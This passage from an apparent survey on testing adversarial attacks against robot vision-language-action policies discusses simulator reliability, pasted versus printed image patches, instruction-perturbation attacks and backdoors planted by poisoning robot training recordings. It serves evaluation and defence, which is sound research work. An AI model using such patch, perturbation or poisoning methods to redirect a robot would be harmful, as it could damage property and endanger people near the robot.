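Badithela and colleagues tested this by having a real arm pick up and place about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, with partial credit in the scoring. For a diffusion policy, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With 60 objects tested both on the arm and in simulation, and 700 tested in simulation only, the width of the 90% interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16, and the method reduced the number of hardware trials needed by more than a quarter. For π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was more than 20%.

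With π0 limited to three easier starting positions, the correlation was about −0.05 and the simulation gave no benefit. The policy did well from those positions, and the simulator couldn't predict the small differences that remained.

Estimating how often an attack works with SureSim would still require running the attack on the real robot, which the simulation was supposed to avoid. With a savings rate of 25%, a test that needs 60 attacked runs on hardware would still need 45. The guarantee also covers only the average over randomly chosen scenes, and an attacker may choose the scene. But for an attack that is safe to try, such as one that moves a plastic bowl to the wrong place, SureSim is a sensible way to get a reliable estimate of the attack's success rate.

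### Simulators that generate video

Building a simulated copy of a real scene takes a lot of work. Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobotArena ∞*, automate this by turning a video of a robot into a simulated scene with solid objects and physics. They compared simulation with reality for three policies on one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded in both settings and one failed in both. This is encouraging, but random guessing would match all three outcomes one time in eight. They acknowledge that current simulators handle fine contact poorly, as when a robot plugs in a charger.

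*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) replaces the physics engine with a neural network trained on videos of real robots. The policy receives an image and chooses an action, and the network generates the next image. A language model with vision then scores the video from 0 to 5. For eight policies, the average scores had a correlation of 0.989 with a large real-world leaderboard. The evaluation took about 100 hours of computing time on one graphics processor, which is much less demanding than thousands of physical runs.

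Neither study tested its simulator under attack, and attacks pose particular problems for generated video. A patch relies on fine detail, which the network would have to redraw correctly in every frame. If the network smoothed the pattern even slightly, the attack might fail for reasons unrelated to the policy. An attacked robot may also make movements that are rare in the training videos, and the network's predictions are least reliable for those movements.

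The scoring could also be wrong. Jeon and colleagues instruct the language model to look for errors made by the video network, such as a disappearing object, and to give credit for progress made before the error. This makes sense for ordinary runs, but under attack the model might misclassify the robot's strange behaviour as a video error, or the patch might distort the model's scoring directly.

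A tester could check for these problems by running the same patch on a real arm and in the generated video, then comparing how much the success rate falls in each. A high correlation between real and generated results on a leaderboard of unattacked policies can't replace that comparison.

### A pasted patch and a printed patch

Most simulated patches aren't objects in the scene. The tester pastes them onto the finished image, as Ye and colleagues do in their simulated tests:

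$$o' = (1-M)\odot o + M\odot\delta$$

Here $o$ is the camera image, $\delta$ is the patch, $M$ is a mask that is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask and patch are the same in every frame, so the policy receives exactly the pixels the attacker tuned.

A printed patch is different in several ways:

- **Angle and distance.** A patch that covers 3.5% of the image when it faces the camera covers about half as much when it is tilted by 60 degrees. At twice the distance, the area falls by another three quarters, to about 0.4%. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that leaves about 220 pixels of the original 1,760.
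- **Light and colour.** A printer can't reproduce every colour, a lamp can cause glare, and the camera adjusts its exposure as the scene changes.
- **Occlusion.** A pasted patch always lies on top of the image, even over the robot's arm. In a real scene, the arm can pass in front of the patch and hide it, often at the moment when the robot is reaching for something.

Camera position also matters. A patch on the table stays at the same pixels in a fixed camera's image until something covers it, but it moves through a wrist camera's image and may leave it completely. A sticker on the gripper would stay almost still in the wrist camera's view, so the pasted gripper patches in Tae and Lee's DRIFT study have a closer physical equivalent than most pasted patches do.

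An attacker can prepare for these effects by tuning the patch on many angles and lighting conditions. The resulting patch should be more reliable but may be weaker in any single view. JPEG compression greatly weakened DRIFT's patches, even those tuned to withstand it. Real cameras often compress their images, and they also add the other effects.

A printed pattern can't reproduce a disturbance of the whole image, because no object on the table can change every pixel by a chosen amount. Li, Yang and Wang state that they don't claim their disturbances would work as physical patterns. Simulated results for whole-image attacks, which are often the strongest kind, therefore apply only to an attacker who has already broken into part of the system.

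### Attacks on physical arms

A few studies tried their attacks on real robots. Ye and colleagues tested printed patches. The one tuned with TRACO redirected the robot in 8 of 15 runs, while one made with the older method succeeded in 4 of 15. The 95% Wilson intervals overlap widely, at about 30% to 75% and 11% to 52%. If the two patches were equally good, a gap of four or more runs would occur about a quarter of the time.

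The trial is decent evidence that a printed patch can make a real robot do the attacker's task, since robots rarely do that task by accident. It is weak evidence that TRACO makes better printed patches, because reliably detecting a true difference between 53% and 27% would take about 50 runs with each patch. The simulated results don't settle the question either, because live tuning helped patches much less than it helped whole-image disturbances.

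Attacks that alter the instruction avoid the problems of printing, because a misspelled word reaches the policy as the same letters in a simulator and on a physical robot. Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested their attack on an SO-100, a low-cost desktop arm, and report that small changes to the instruction could redirect it too. Physical trials are a harder test of this attack than simulated ones, because objects never return to exactly the positions they were in when the attacker rehearsed.

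The AttackVLA study also tried its backdoor on a physical Franka arm. Backdoors may carry over to physical robots more easily than patches. If the attacker poisons recordings of the real robot, the policy learns the trigger from images with real lighting and camera noise, so the attack doesn't have to transfer from simulation. The attacker's main obstacle is getting access to the training data.

Some physical trials don't test the closed loop. The replays in the ANNIE study, for example, showed only that a real arm could make the recorded movements.

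### What policy simulators leave out

Li, Yang and Wang say that a physical test of their attack would need a separate safety layer, conservative limits on motion and force, and supervision suited to the hardware. A robot in use may have these protections in addition to its policy, but LIBERO includes none of them.

A simulation that leaves out a robot's automatic safety stops can make an attack look more dangerous than it is. Many real arms stop when a joint meets too much resistance. If a patch drives such an arm into the table, the arm halts, and the attacker has interrupted the work but may not have broken anything. In ManiGuard's simulation, the monitor only observes, and the run continues after a violation. The simulated arm can therefore keep colliding after a real arm with automatic stops would have halted.

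These protections should do much less against redirection, where the robot smoothly performs the wrong task, than against attacks that cause wild movements. A robot that puts the bowl on the stove instead of on the plate moves at normal speed and with normal force, so it exceeds no limit. An emergency stop helps only if a person is watching and realises in time that the stove is the wrong place.

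LIBERO's scenes also contain no people, who could be hurt, reach across the table or unplug the robot. A wrong movement is more serious when someone is nearby, but that person may also stop it early. Tests without people can't show which effect is larger, and testing with people would risk injuring them.

The simulators also leave out the computers and networks around the policy. In August 2026, a security researcher reported a takeover of Unitree's G1 humanoid robot through Bluetooth. No policy benchmark would detect this weakness or show whether it had been patched, because it isn't in the policy. An attacker who controls the robot's computer may be able to command the motors directly, without having to fool the camera.

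This also affects how seriously to take whole-image attacks. Studies of these attacks usually assume that the attacker can change the camera feed but can't command the arm. That is plausible if the robot sends its images over a network to a policy on a remote server and the attacker can alter the images on the way but not the replies. If the camera, policy and motor controller share one computer, an attacker who gets in may well control all three. To judge whether a whole-image attack matters for a particular robot, a tester should therefore first check which connections an outsider could reach.
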